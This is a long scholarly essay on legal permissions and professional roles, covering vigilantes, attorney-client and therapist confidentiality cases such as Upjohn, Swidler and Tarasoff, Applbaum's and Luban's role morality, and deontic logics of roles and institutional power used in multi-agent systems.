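He argues that leaving enforcement to private people would produce too little of it. Pursuing a criminal is expensive, and most of the benefits go to others. A drunk driver who hits nobody leaves no victim with a reason to pursue him, and a violent offender may frighten his victims into silence. Too little enforcement would weaken deterrence, which is thought to depend mainly on how likely offenders are to be convicted. Private enforcement would also take time and money that people could spend on their own lives. Officials can do this work as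 a paid job, with training and equipment.

Instrumentalism can give a different answer for each power, so it can explain why the law lets private people make some arrests but not pass sentence. Yusari Khaliliyeh thinks statists have trouble explaining this. But statists can reply that private people can still have reason to help officials, which he allows is consistent with their view. Section 24A lets a citizen arrest a suspect to stop him making off before a constable can take charge of him, which looks like such help.

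Vigilantes are a harder test for instrumentalism. Suppose a woman has conclusive proof that a man committed a robbery, and she locks him up for as long as a court would have. A statist can say she failed to achieve what matters, because she could not act for the community, but an instrumentalist has to admit that she may have achieved it. Yusari Khaliliyeh accepts that some vigilantes do nothing wrong, but argues that the state may still convict and punish them. He recognises that this conflicts with the principle that the criminal law should punish only wrongdoing, but argues that the principle is ordinarily outweighed in these cases.

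This is hard to accept. The best argument for it seems to be that many people would wrongly believe they had conclusive proof, and an exception for vigilantes who are right would encourage them to act too. The same argument applies to the prison officer who is sure what the sentence will be, and to the police officer who is sure he would get a warrant. On either view, the vigilante has no legal permission, even if she chose the punishment well.

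### Four separate conditions

A statement of a permission like the one to search a house has to keep four conditions apart, because a search can fail any one of them while meeting the other three:

- **The actor's role.** A private detective may not carry out a warrant that authorises the police to search.
- **The decision-maker's authority.** A warrant signed by the officer's own sergeant permits nothing if sergeants have no power to issue warrants.
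- **An actual decision.** If a justice of the peace would have granted a warrant but nobody applied for one, the officer may not search.
- **Scope.** A warrant to look for a stolen car in the garage does not permit the officer to read letters in the bedroom.

The actor and the decision-maker can be the same person, as when a constable makes an arrest without a warrant. Self-defence requires no particular role or earlier decision, but its scope is still limited, because the force must be necessary and proportionate.

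## Professional privilege and what a profession permits

Professional privilege protects communications made within a professional relationship from disclosure. It is distinct from both a professional's permission to act and her duty of confidence. A surgeon who takes out a patient's appendix has permission to wound him, and her duty of confidence forbids her to tell her friends what she found. If the patient later ends up in court, privilege in many American states stops the other side from making her repeat what he told her.

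The surgeon has her permission to cut and her duty of confidence whether or not anyone goes to court, but the privilege limits what a court can do. A court normally has the power to order a witness to answer, but it lacks that power over privileged communications. Hohfeld called this kind of protection an immunity, which helps to separate it from the permission and the duty.

### The surgeon and the tattooist

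Brendan McCarthy, an English tattooist and piercer, removed one customer's ear and another's nipple, and split a third customer's tongue to look like a reptile's. All three had consented. He had no medical training and used no anaesthetic, according to an update to a criminal law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018). He argued in the Court of Appeal that the law of assault should exempt him as it exempts surgeons and boxers. The judges did not accept consent as a defence and found "no proper analogy" even with tattooing and piercing, as Charles Foster quotes them on an Oxford ethics blog. McCarthy later pleaded guilty and received a 40-month prison sentence, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

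A surgeon also needs more than consent. Serjeants' Inn's *Medical Treatment*, a textbook by London barristers, suggests that, outside standard cosmetic surgery, surgeons should remove healthy parts of the body only in rare cases, where a patient with capacity has given fully informed consent and every other treatment has failed. Even then, it suggests that they take legal advice first.

In the House of Lords' *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), Lord Goff stated that doctors must stop treating an adult of sound mind who refuses treatment, even if the refusal is unreasonable and the patient will die. Anthony Bland could neither consent nor refuse, because injuries from the Hillsborough stadium disaster had left him permanently unconscious. His doctor wanted to end life support, but a coroner warned the doctor that he might face prosecution, so the hospital trust asked the courts to declare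 that ending it would be lawful. Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that the case depended on how far doctors may continue to invade a patient's body without his consent. If they no longer had permission to feed Bland artificially, they could not breach a duty by stopping. The Lords agreed that the doctors could stop.

### What a client tells a lawyer

A lawyer who gossips about a client at dinner breaches her duty of confidence, although no court is involved. That duty is also wider than the privilege, since it covers things she learns about the client from other people. Professional rules set the exceptions to the duty separately from those to the privilege. *Revisiting the Crime-Fraud Exception*, a law review article, notes that the American Bar Association's model rules let lawyers disclose confidences in several situations.

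The privilege has a narrower definition. *Revisiting the Crime-Fraud Exception* (2009) cites the best-known one, by John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the standard American treatise on evidence. It has eight elements:

1. Someone seeks legal advice
2. from a professional legal adviser acting in that capacity.
3. The communication relates to that purpose,
4. and the client makes it
5. in confidence.
6. If the client wishes, the law then protects it permanently
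7. from disclosure by the client or the adviser,
8. unless the client waives the protection.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) illustrates several of these elements. In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, an American drug company, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Gerard Thomas, the company's chief lawyer, sent its foreign managers a questionnaire about such payments, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and other employees. Upjohn reported some of the payments to the authorities. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

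An appeals court held that the privilege covered only senior people who would direct the company's response to the legal advice. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the privilege exists because lawyers can give good advice only if clients tell them everything, and in a large company the people who know the facts are often junior. The employees had spoken to Thomas while he was "acting as such", meaning as the company's lawyer, so that the company could get legal advice, and the company had kept their answers confidential.

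The privilege protects what a client told a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A manager could refuse to tell the IRS what he wrote to Thomas, but he could not refuse to say whether he had paid a minister just because he had already told a lawyer. The Court therefore reasoned that the privilege left the IRS no worse off than if the employees had never spoken to the lawyers. The IRS had itself interviewed about 25 of the employees.

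People still misread this distinction. *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes the case of a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who said that her employer had not accommodated her hearing disability. In 2025, she relied on the distinction to seek the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her complaint. She could ask the county's employees what had happened, but the notes were not outside the privilege just because they were about facts.

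The privilege belongs to the client because it exists to encourage clients to speak frankly. No sensible client would confide in Thomas if he could reveal the answers whenever he liked. And if he could withhold them against the client's wishes, he could use the privilege to hide his own mistakes. In *Upjohn* the client was the company, so it could decide to hand over a manager's answers even if that ruined the manager.

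Waiver is a power in Hohfeld's sense, because a client who waives the privilege restores the court's power to demand an answer. Showing the communication to outsiders can usually waive the privilege too, but accidental disclosure may not. A secretary to L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of the Church of Scientology, gave away tapes of conversations with lawyers because she thought they were blank. The lower courts held that this did not waive the privilege, although American courts have disagreed about whether accidental disclosure does.

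### The same words to different listeners

The same sentence can be privileged in one setting and not in another. Suppose one of Upjohn's managers says, "I paid the minister." If he says it to Thomas during the investigation, the company can keep it out of court. If he says it to a colleague over lunch, the company cannot, because the colleague is not a legal adviser. The privilege also does not apply if he tells Thomas as gossip at a party, because he is not seeking legal advice, or in a crowded lift, because he is not speaking in confidence.

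The listener may be a lawyer and still be the wrong one. In 1997, a federal appeals court ordered the White House to hand over its lawyers' notes of conversations with Hillary Clinton. The Los Angeles Times' *Privilege Ruling Disturbs Lawyers* reports that Judge Pasco Bowman broadly rejected the idea of a "governmental attorney-client privilege", on the ground that public servants have a general duty to favour disclosure. The next year, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether a lawyer in the Office of the President could refuse to answer a grand jury's questions about possible crimes. It held that he could not. A private lawyer who heard the same things from the same official, as his client, could have refused. (In *United States v. Heppner*, in 2026, a judge held that a defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot were not privileged either.)

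### When the client is dead

In July 1993, Vincent Foster, the deputy White House counsel, met a private lawyer, James Hamilton, to discuss possible investigations into the firing of White House Travel Office staff. Hamilton took notes, and one of the first words he wrote was "Privileged". Foster killed himself nine days later. After a federal grand jury demanded the notes, the case reached the Supreme Court in 1998 as *Swidler & Berlin v. United States*.

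The appeals court had held that after a client's death, judges should weigh how important the information is to a criminal case against the client's interest in secrecy. The Supreme Court rejected this approach by six votes to three. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court reasoned that people also worry about what will happen after they die, and may fear for their reputation, friends or family. A client also cannot know during the conversation whether a court will later find it important, and the Court had already said in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is hardly better than none.

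Courts had long made one exception to a dead client's privilege, in disputes between heirs over a will. The prosecutor argued that if settling an estate was a good enough reason to break the client's confidence, solving a crime must be too. The Court replied that disclosure in such disputes helps carry out the client's wishes, and that there was no reason to think the same of disclosure to a grand jury.

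Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1998) argued in dissent that a dead client has less to fear from disclosure, because he cannot go to prison, and that the courts have more need of his lawyer's evidence, because they can no longer question him. Prosecutors could make a living client testify by promising not to use his answers against him. This is a good argument against relying on *Upjohn* here, because the distinction between communications and facts keeps the loss of evidence small only if somebody can still be asked about the facts.

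O'Connor's hardest case is *State v. Macumber* (1976), in which a man on trial for murder wanted the court to hear that another man, by then dead, had confessed to the killing to his own lawyers. Arizona's Supreme Court held that the privilege survived the client's death. O'Connor thought that protecting an innocent defendant should matter more than keeping a dead man's secrets. According to *Dead men's lawyers tell no tales* (Kramer, 1999), the majority in *Swidler* left open what should happen when a defendant's constitutional rights are at stake.

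The majority admitted that there was little evidence on whether disclosure after death would make clients less frank. In California, the privilege ends once the dead client's estate has been distributed. If clients there turned out to be as open with their lawyers as clients elsewhere, the argument for a permanent privilege would be much weaker.

### Advice on the next crime

Attorney-client privilege has to protect wrongdoers, since they also need lawyers. Under the crime-fraud exception, it protects a client who asks how to defend himself against a fraud charge but not one who asks how to commit another fraud. The exception depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even if the lawyer suspected nothing.

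The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Zolin* (1989) concerned the Scientology tapes. The IRS was investigating Hubbard's taxes and thought the recorded conversations were about planning future crimes. The trial judge saw partial transcripts, which the IRS had lawfully obtained from a confidential source. He thought they tended to show past fraud but gave no clear sign of plans for more, and he held that the tapes were privileged. The appeals court went further and held that the IRS could prove the exception applied only with evidence independent of the conversations.

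Letting a judge listen to a conversation to decide whether it is privileged already takes away some of the client's secrecy. But the best evidence of why a client consulted a lawyer is usually what the client said to the lawyer, so a strict ban on listening would make the exception almost impossible to prove. A California court had refused to consider the content of the same tapes because the state's evidence rules did not allow it.

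The Supreme Court adopted a two-step procedure. The party that wants the material must first show facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that a private review by the judge may reveal evidence that the exception applies. It can use any lawfully obtained evidence that no court has found to be privileged, including partial transcripts. The judge then decides whether to review the material, considering factors such as its volume and apparent importance. The judge's review does not itself end the privilege.

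### A duty that strangers do not have

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. They detained him briefly but released him because he seemed rational, and Moore's superior ordered no further action. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October.

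That is the account in her parents' complaint, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether it gave them grounds to sue. People generally have no legal duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. If Poddar had told a friend, the friend could have kept quiet without breaking the law. But someone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or to the victim may have such a duty. The court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. Earlier cases had similarly required doctors to warn the families of patients with contagious diseases. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tatiana, so her parents could not sue them for failing to warn her.

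If a therapist concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous, or a competent therapist would have concluded this, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

The same relationship also gives the therapist a duty of confidence, and the court had to decide how the two duties fit together. A therapist may reveal a confidence only if this is necessary to avert danger to others, and must then do so discreetly and reveal no more than is needed. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." The word "privilege" is confusing here because a privilege usually concerns testimony, and a phone call to Tatiana would not have been testimony. The obstacle to calling her was the duty of confidence. California had a privilege for what patients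 tell psychotherapists, with an exception for dangerous patients, and the court used that exception as a guide to how the legislature had balanced secrecy and safety.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The majority replied that an unnecessary warning does much less harm than a killing, and that therapists need only show ordinary professional skill. Justice Mosk agreed that Tatiana's parents could sue, but only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have held therapists liable for failing to predict violence, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it. His objection to that liability seems right. The majority explained why therapists should act on their predictions, but not how a court could tell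 that a therapist should have made one.

The therapists also argued that patients would stop talking if their therapists could repeat what they heard. A similar argument succeeded in *Swidler* but failed in *Tarasoff*. The difference may be that the grand jury in *Swidler* was investigating past events, while Tatiana was still alive when Poddar made his threat. The crime-fraud exception makes a similar distinction between past and future.

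### Whether a role can make a wrong act right

The rules so far cover what the law permits or requires, not whether a professional who follows them does anything morally wrong. *Moral Excess* (2000), an article on legal ethics, introduces this moral question with Lady Mason, a character in an Anthony Trollope novel who forged an addition to her husband's will to benefit her baby son. Twenty years later she stands trial for perjury, and barristers who have come to suspect her guilt get her acquitted, partly by confusing an honest witness. Trollope seems to have thought they were wrong to do this. The American Bar Association's model rules offer the lawyers some support, stating that representing clients does not mean endorsing their activities.

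In *Ethics for Adversaries*, the philosopher Arthur Applbaum (2000) approaches the question through a more extreme profession, that of executioner. Charles-Henri Sanson became chief executioner of Paris in 1778. He served Louis XVI until the Revolution, then executed him and went on to execute members of each faction that lost power. Applbaum constructs the best defence he can for Sanson and finds it strikingly similar to the defences that lawyers, politicians and journalists give of themselves. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Applbaum sees Sanson as a professional who thought that the norms of his role bound him, not as a bureaucrat who obeyed whoever was in charge. This helps to explain how Sanson could serve both the king and the king's enemies without feeling inconsistent.

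One defence is that the role changes what the act is. On this view, Sanson carried out sentences rather than killing people, and a barrister who misleads a jury is advocating rather than lying. Defenders of this view would say that anyone who asks how a role can permit lying has misunderstood what lawyers do. Applbaum replies that a profession can add a new description of an act but cannot remove the old one. Sanson carried out a sentence and also killed a man. Lady Mason's barristers were cross-examining a witness and also trying to make the jury believe something they thought was probably false. People can still judge the act under the old description. A related defence attributes the act to the role rather than the person, but the person also performed it.

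Applbaum also imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone cheats and harms others for their own gain. In Roland, people appoint each other as trustees and faithfully do the same things on each other's behalf. The victims are no better off in Roland, but its people are proud of their virtue. Their promises to serve their clients don't justify the harm, because a promise to wrong a third person, such as a contract killer's, has no moral force.

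Applbaum seems right about descriptions, but they show only that an act needs a justification. "She cut him open" remains true of a surgeon who has done nothing wrong. To decide whether an act is justified, Applbaum asks whether the people it harms would accept the reasons for it if they were reasonable. The surgeon's patient would, and has usually said so. It is much less clear that the people Sanson guillotined during the Terror would. But Applbaum takes this test from contractualism, a family of moral theories that he says he will assume and not defend. He concedes that if only the total of benefits and burdens matters, there is no deep objection to a profession whose benefits equal its burdens.

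### The division of labour

A better defence of Lady Mason's barristers is that, although they misled the jury, the trial needed them to take her side. The prosecutor looks for evidence of guilt, the defence lawyer looks for weaknesses in it, and the jury decides. If defence lawyers abandoned every client they suspected, they would be deciding guilt themselves, without the authority to do so. They would also sometimes be wrong, and clients who feared being abandoned would tell them less. Each professional therefore acts on only some of the relevant reasons, so that the trial as a whole can take account of all of them.

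Applbaum distinguishes three versions of this argument. The boldest, often made about markets, is that everyone does better if each person pursues a narrow aim. A more modest version, often used to defend lawyers and soldiers, is that if some people are partisan, it is best for everyone to be, though it might be better still if nobody were. The weakest is only that the institution keeps the damage from partisanship under control.

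All three depend on a mechanism that turns partisan acts into good results. For lawyers, that mechanism presumably requires two sides of roughly equal skill. In the modest version, one lawyer has a reason to be partisan because the other lawyer is. This argument has little force when a bank's lawyer faces a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer.

Applbaum's other objection is that an arrangement can be good without every act inside it being right. It may be good for a society to tolerate many conflicting beliefs, but this gives nobody a reason to spread a belief they know to be false. He thinks a more promising defence is the principle of fair play, that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should accept their share of its burdens. This might permit hard tactics against an opposing business or candidate who uses them too. It is a weaker justification for using them against the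 honest witness in Lady Mason's trial, who did not choose to take part.

### Luban's chain of justifications

David Luban, an American legal philosopher, calls the lawyer's usual defence the "adversary system excuse". In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), he argues that it works only if the institution does enough good to justify it, the institution needs the role, the role needs the particular duty, and the duty requires the particular act. Showing that courts are valuable is therefore not enough to defend what a lawyer did in a particular case.

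The early links in the justification seem strong for Lady Mason's barristers. Criminal trials protect people from wrongful punishment, trials need defence lawyers, and defence lawyers need to test the evidence. Luban himself accepts very partisan criminal defence because it protects individuals against the state. The last link is weaker, because a lawyer could test an honest witness's memory without trying to confuse him.

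Luban thinks the chain is weaker in most civil cases. He argues that the adversary system has only a pragmatic justification there, because it is no worse than the alternatives and replacing it would be disruptive. Such a justification can excuse small wrongs but not serious ones. A defender could answer that many worthwhile institutions have no better justification, and that people still need to rely on those institutions' instructions.

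The need to rely on a role is also the main difficulty for Luban's approach. If lawyers reconsider each duty whenever it leads to a bad result, clients cannot know in advance what their lawyers will do for them. The Supreme Court refused to balance interests case by case in *Swidler* for this reason. This is a strong argument for settling most questions by a general rule, but it does not show that the rule should have no exceptions. In *Macumber*, the courts were worth having, they needed lawyers, and the lawyers needed their clients' trust. It is much harder to show that this trust required the court to exclude a dead man's confession while someone else stood trial for the killings.

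## Logics of acting in a role

A judge can apply a rule written in ordinary English and settle hard cases as they arise, but a program that determines what someone may do needs the rule in a form from which it can derive the answer. Deontic logic provides such forms by adding a few symbols to ordinary logic.

If p is a statement, such as "the family knows the diagnosis", then O p means that p ought to be true and P p means that p is allowed to be true. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then". P p is short for ¬O¬p, so p is permitted exactly when ¬p is not obligatory. This is Hohfeld's idea of permission as the absence of a duty, applied to states of affairs instead of acts. F p is short for O¬p and means that p must not be true.

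Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, sets out the standard system. O p is true if p holds in every ideal version of the present situation, and there is always at least one ideal version. This gives three principles:

- O(p → q) → (O p → O q).
- O p → P p, so p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory.
- Every logical truth is obligatory.

It follows that if p logically guarantees q, then O p guarantees O q.

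None of these formulas mentions a person. "The family ought to know" could be true because the doctor must tell them, because the patient must, or because it would simply be good if they knew. If the family never finds out, the formula shows that something went wrong but not who is responsible. A hospital's confidentiality rule is just as hard to write down, because it forbids the doctor from telling the family but leaves the patient free to tell them.

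### Adding the person who acts

Logicians including Stig Kanger, Ingmar Pörn and Lars Lindahl dealt with this by adding an operator for action. E(a) p means "a brings it about that p", and leaves out how a did it. As Carmo reports, most versions share these principles:

- E(a) p → p. Bringing something about means succeeding.
- (E(a) p ∧ E(a) q) → E(a)(p ∧ q).
- If p is a logical truth, then ¬E(a) p, because nobody brings about what was bound to be true anyway.
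- If p and q are logically equivalent, so are E(a) p and E(a) q.

A personal duty is then O E(a) p, a personal permission is P E(a) p, and a personal ban is O¬E(a) p. The ban is weaker than a duty to prevent p, which is O E(a)¬p. A nurse who must not reveal a diagnosis does not therefore have to stop the patient's cousin from revealing it.

Carmo uses the new operator to show that a hospital rule denying patients the right to see their own records can be ambiguous. It could mean only that the doctor may read the record and the patient may not. Or it could also require the doctor to see to it that the patient does not read the record. A doctor who leaves the file open on the patient's bed breaks the rule in the second sense but not in the first.

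Combining the two operators causes a problem. Suppose a physiotherapist has a duty to get a patient to walk. If she succeeds, the patient walks. In the standard system, whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory, so it implies that the patient has a duty to walk, which Carmo calls clearly unacceptable. By similar reasoning, if one lawyer had a duty to get a contract signed, no other lawyer could have a duty to prevent it, even if she had promised her own client that she would.

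Carmo's solution is to give up the principle that the logical consequences of an obligation are also obligatory. The model directly specifies which statements are obligatory in each situation, instead of deriving this from ideal situations. This blocks the bad inferences but also many good ones, which the logician must restore one at a time.

### Adding the role

Even E(a) p is not enough when one person has several roles. In Carmo's example, a company's administrator is allowed to drive the company car on duty but not on holiday, although the man, the car and the result he brings about are the same. If he crashes, the company probably has to pay for the damage only if he was on duty.

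Olga Pacheco worked out a logic for such cases in a doctoral thesis supervised by Carmo, *Especificação Normativa de Agentes Institucionais e da Interacção entre Agentes* (2001). The thesis adds an operator that can be written E(a as r) p, meaning "a, acting in role r, brings it about that p". A role can be a relation to someone else, such as "doctor of Tom". In this logic, agents always act in some role, and an agent acting in no special capacity acts in the role of "itself", which every agent holds.

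Pacheco applies these principles to E(a as r) too, except the one about logical truths, which she leaves undecided. She also adds two more:

- E(a as r) p → E(a) p. Whatever someone does in a role, that person does.
- E(a as r) p → a holds r. An impostor may pretend to act as a doctor but never does so.

For duties and permissions, she keeps O p → P p and restores limited forms of two of the lost inferences. Two duties that a person has in the same role imply a duty to do both, but duties in different roles need not. And if one act guarantees another, permission for the first implies permission for the second. For example, if an estate agent's sale counts as the owner's sale, the agent may sell only if the owner may. The same inference does not hold for duties, since the agent may have a contractual duty to sell the house even though the owner has no duty to sell it.

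Carmo defines "role r has a duty to bring about p" as "for every x, if x holds r, then O E(x as r) p", and defines permissions and bans in the same way. So when a patient gets a new doctor, the role's duties and permissions pass to the new doctor without any change to the rule.

This works better for permissions and bans than for duties. If five people hold the role "ward nurse" and the role has a duty to bring it about that Tom has had his tablet, then each of the five has a duty to do so personally. It would be more natural to require at least one of them to do it, but Carmo objects, in the case of groups, that if nobody acts, there is no way to tell who is responsible. A hospital avoids the problem by making one nurse responsible for each patient.

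Pacheco rejects two assumptions that would simplify the logic: that people may do as themselves whatever they may do in some role, and the reverse. The administrator may use the company car only as administrator. He might be free to air his political opinions only as himself, because if he aired them as administrator, customers might take them for the company's.

### The doctor who is also a brother

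Suppose Tom is in hospital, and the doctor treating him is his brother Daniel. Tom has not agreed to let the hospital tell anyone what is wrong with him. In their family, a brother who learns that another is seriously ill is expected to tell their parents. Daniel tells them the diagnosis over dinner. If k stands for "the parents know the diagnosis", the case looks like this:

1. Daniel holds the roles "doctor of Tom" and "brother of Tom".
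2. Doctors of Tom must not bring about k in that role, so O¬E(Daniel as doctor) k.
3. Brothers of Tom must bring about k in that role, so O E(Daniel as brother) k.

Lines 2 and 3 are consistent because they are about different statements. Since obligation implies permission, Daniel may tell his parents as Tom's brother but not as Tom's doctor. If he spoke as a brother, he did his duty and broke no rule. If he spoke as a doctor, he broke the hospital's rule and, strictly speaking, has still not done his duty as a brother.

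Without roles, line 2 becomes O¬E(Daniel) k and line 3 becomes O E(Daniel) k. Line 3 then implies P E(Daniel) k, which contradicts line 2. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program using these rules could also derive that Daniel ought to burn down the hospital. Somebody would have to delete one of the lines. Deleting the ban in line 2 would leave Daniel no more bound to silence than a third brother who works in a bank, while deleting the duty in line 3 would mean he owes his parents no more than any other doctor would.

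But this solution seems too lenient toward Daniel. He knows the diagnosis because he read Tom's scan, and a doctor's duty of confidence does not end when he leaves work. To express this, the ban has to cover Daniel in every role: O¬E(Daniel) k. Anything he does as a brother is something he does, so by Pacheco's principle about permissions, he may not tell his parents as a brother either, which contradicts line 3.

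Roles therefore remove the contradiction only if each duty applies to a single role. If one duty applies whatever role the person is in, the duties still conflict, and somebody must change a rule or decide which duty takes priority. It would probably be best to change the family's rule so that a brother has to pass on only what he learned as a brother. If Tom had told Daniel the news at home, before Daniel became his doctor, the family's rule would apply and the hospital's arguably would not. However, E(a as r) p represents only the role in which Daniel speaks, so both rules would need an extra condition for the role in which he learned the news.

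### In which role he spoke

The logic can show what follows if Daniel spoke as a doctor or as a brother, but the others at dinner observed only that he spoke. Carmo therefore separates what a person directly does from what the act counts as under an institution's rules, and gives several examples of such rules, which lead to very different results for Daniel.

One rule is that certain acts always belong to a role. A notary who signs a legal document always signs as a notary. If revealing a patient's diagnosis is such an act, Daniel spoke as a doctor. Another rule is that the role depends on where the act happens, so anything a company's president does in the company's building is done as president. Under that rule, Daniel would have spoken as a doctor on the ward but not at his parents' table.

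A third rule is that an act counts as done in every role the person holds. Under this rule, Daniel's sentence fulfilled his duty as a brother and broke his duty as a doctor. A fourth rule counts an act as done in a role only if the role permits it. Nobody could then break a role's ban, because the forbidden act would not count as done in that role. This rule suits a computer system that refuses requests a role does not permit, but it is useless for judging what someone has already done.

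People can also signal their role. In another of Carmo's examples, a man shows the deeds to a building before signing the papers to sell it, and so signs as its owner. Daniel might have begun, "I'm telling you this as your son." But if announcing a role were enough, people would announce whichever role permitted what they wanted to do. Pacheco observes that some people cannot easily step out of a role. A country's president can hardly appear in public as just another member of a football club. A doctor talking about his own patient seems to be in a similar position.

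Each of Carmo's rules belongs to a particular institution, so the hospital can classify Daniel's remark as made by a doctor while his family classifies it as made by a brother. The logic can represent both classifications without contradiction, but it has no rule for choosing between them, which a disciplinary tribunal would have to do.

### Norms as records

Programmers who build multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and interact, often use something simpler than a logic. They store each norm as a tuple, a record with a fixed list of fields:

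| Field | The hospital's rule | The family's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Obligation |
| Activation condition | Tom becomes a patient | A brother learns that Tom is seriously ill |
| Content | Telling Tom's parents the diagnosis | Telling Tom's parents the diagnosis |
| Expiry | Tom consents | The parents know |
| Target class | Doctors of Tom | Brothers of Tom |

The software applies the norm to every member of the target class when the activation condition becomes true, and stops when the expiry condition is met. If Tom signs a consent form on Thursday, the tuple for the hospital's rule lapses that day. This approach is easy to program and, unlike Carmo's logic, handles time. Carmo admits that his operators describe a static situation and cannot express what was true before and after an act.

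The target class picks out people, though, not the capacity in which they act. Daniel belongs to both classes, so from the moment he reads the scan he has a duty to tell his parents and a duty not to. The programmer could change the content to "telling them as a doctor", but the software would then need a way to identify those acts, which is the same problem as before. There is also no field for the authority that issued the norm. The programmer could add one, but the software would still need a rule for using it.

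Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, point out that obligations and prohibitions can be treated as constraints on behaviour, but that this does not seem to work for permissions. Software can check whether an agent has met its obligations, but no behaviour violates a permission. A rule that doctors may open a file therefore changes nothing unless another rule forbids it, and then the software needs to know which rule takes precedence. Partly for this reason, Boella and colleagues prefer to represent norms in a general theory such as deontic logic.

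They also stress that agents can break norms, so a system has to specify what follows a violation, such as a sanction. This is unnecessary if the system makes the forbidden act impossible, but Daniel's hospital cannot prevent him from talking at dinner.

### Roles as parts of institutions

Pacheco's logic allows any property or relationship to be a role if it matters to what someone may do, such as being a father or owning a building. Neither this logic nor a target class requires a role to come from an institution. Boella and van der Torre (2007), in *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, take a narrower view and argue that the definition of a social role is part of the definition of its institution. For example, there is no president without a state whose constitution defines the office, and the state would be a different one if its constitution did not define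 that office.

Their formal model describes an institution as if it were an agent with beliefs and goals, although only real agents can act. The institution attributes beliefs and goals to each of its roles. The goals represent the role's responsibilities and the beliefs represent its expertise, and whoever plays the role should act as if both were their own. Institutions also give roles powers, such as a director's power to commit a department to a purchase by signing an order.

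This shows where a duty comes from and who can change it. If the hospital redefines a treating doctor's duties, Daniel's duties as a doctor change, but his duties as a brother do not. The approach also lets one role play another, as when an employee becomes a project leader. Daniel is acting as a hospital employee when he treats Tom, so he could lose both roles at once if the hospital dismissed him. A tuple with the target class "doctors of Tom" does not represent this connection between the roles.

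The model fits the brother less well. Boella and van der Torre suggest treating a family as an informal institution, but they set aside roles that people constantly renegotiate. How much a brother has to tell his parents may be renegotiated in this way. Their model also links each role to a single player, so a hospital with forty doctors needs forty doctor roles, while Pacheco's needs only one role with forty holders.

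The model handles conflicts by giving every agent, institution and role its own ranking of goals. The hospital can rank Tom's confidentiality above his parents' wish to know, while Daniel can rank them the other way round. The rankings would help predict what Daniel will do and how the hospital will react. They do not show what he ought to do, because that depends on whose ranking should prevail.

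### When one person holds many roles

Pacheco requires a person's duties to be consistent within each role but not between roles. This is realistic, since people do have conflicting duties, but it doesn't tell them which duty to follow. Declaring two roles incompatible can prevent the conflict. Nobody can play football for both Porto and Benfica, and a member of an association's audit board cannot also sit on the board it audits. A hospital could forbid doctors to treat their own relatives. That would have prevented Daniel's conflict, but it doesn't help if he is the only doctor on duty when Tom arrives.

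The other way is to say what the combined role "doctor and brother of the patient" requires. Pacheco warns that this is not always the sum of what the two roles require, since one may override the other. She leaves the general problem open and, for now, requires the designer to spell out the norms of any combined role in advance.

That could be a lot of work, since ten roles have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty roles have more than a million. Pacheco also allows chains, such as acting as the representative of someone who is acting as a company's administrator, which add more cases.

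The task is somewhat easier than these numbers suggest, because most combinations never occur or cause no conflict. If conflicts arise only between two roles at a time, ten roles give 45 pairs to check. Designers can also save work by making one role a sub-role of another, so that a head of department has every permission of a department member. But they still have to notice which pairs conflict, and they might well overlook a role such as "brother" when listing a hospital's roles.

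## Logics of authorisation and exception

A police officer who may not search a house at nine o'clock may search it at ten if a justice of the peace has signed a warrant in the meantime. Thorburn used cases like this to argue that an officer needs somebody's decision as well as a role. Carmo and Pacheco's operators represent who acts and in which role, but a logic of authorisation also has to represent how one person's decision changes what another person may do.

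### What a signature counts as

The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave the standard account of institutional power in 1996. They start by observing that institutions treat some acts as other acts. At an auction, for example, raising a hand counts as making a bid. They write x ⇒ₛ y for "in institution s, x counts as y". People have institutional power if what they do counts, in the institution, as bringing about a new state of affairs there.

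Suppose s is the court system, j is a justice of the peace and w is a document. With E(j) p for "j brings it about that p", as before, the justice's power is:

E(j) signed(w) ⇒ₛ E(j) issued(w)

When the justice signs the form, she issues a warrant, because a rule of the court system connects her signature with a warrant. No such rule covers a shopkeeper, so his signature on the same form does not issue one.

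Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, list three principles of this logic:

- If x counts as y and x counts as z, then x counts as "y and z".
- If x counts as z and y counts as z, then "x or y" counts as z.
- If x counts as y and y counts as z, then x counts as z.

The last principle allows counts-as rules to be chained. If signing counts as issuing a warrant, and issuing a warrant counts as authorising a search, then signing counts as authorising a search. Some logicians have criticised this principle, though Jones and Sergot could not find a counterexample. Others make counts-as rules defeasible, so that exceptions can block them. For example, signing at gunpoint might not count as issuing a warrant.

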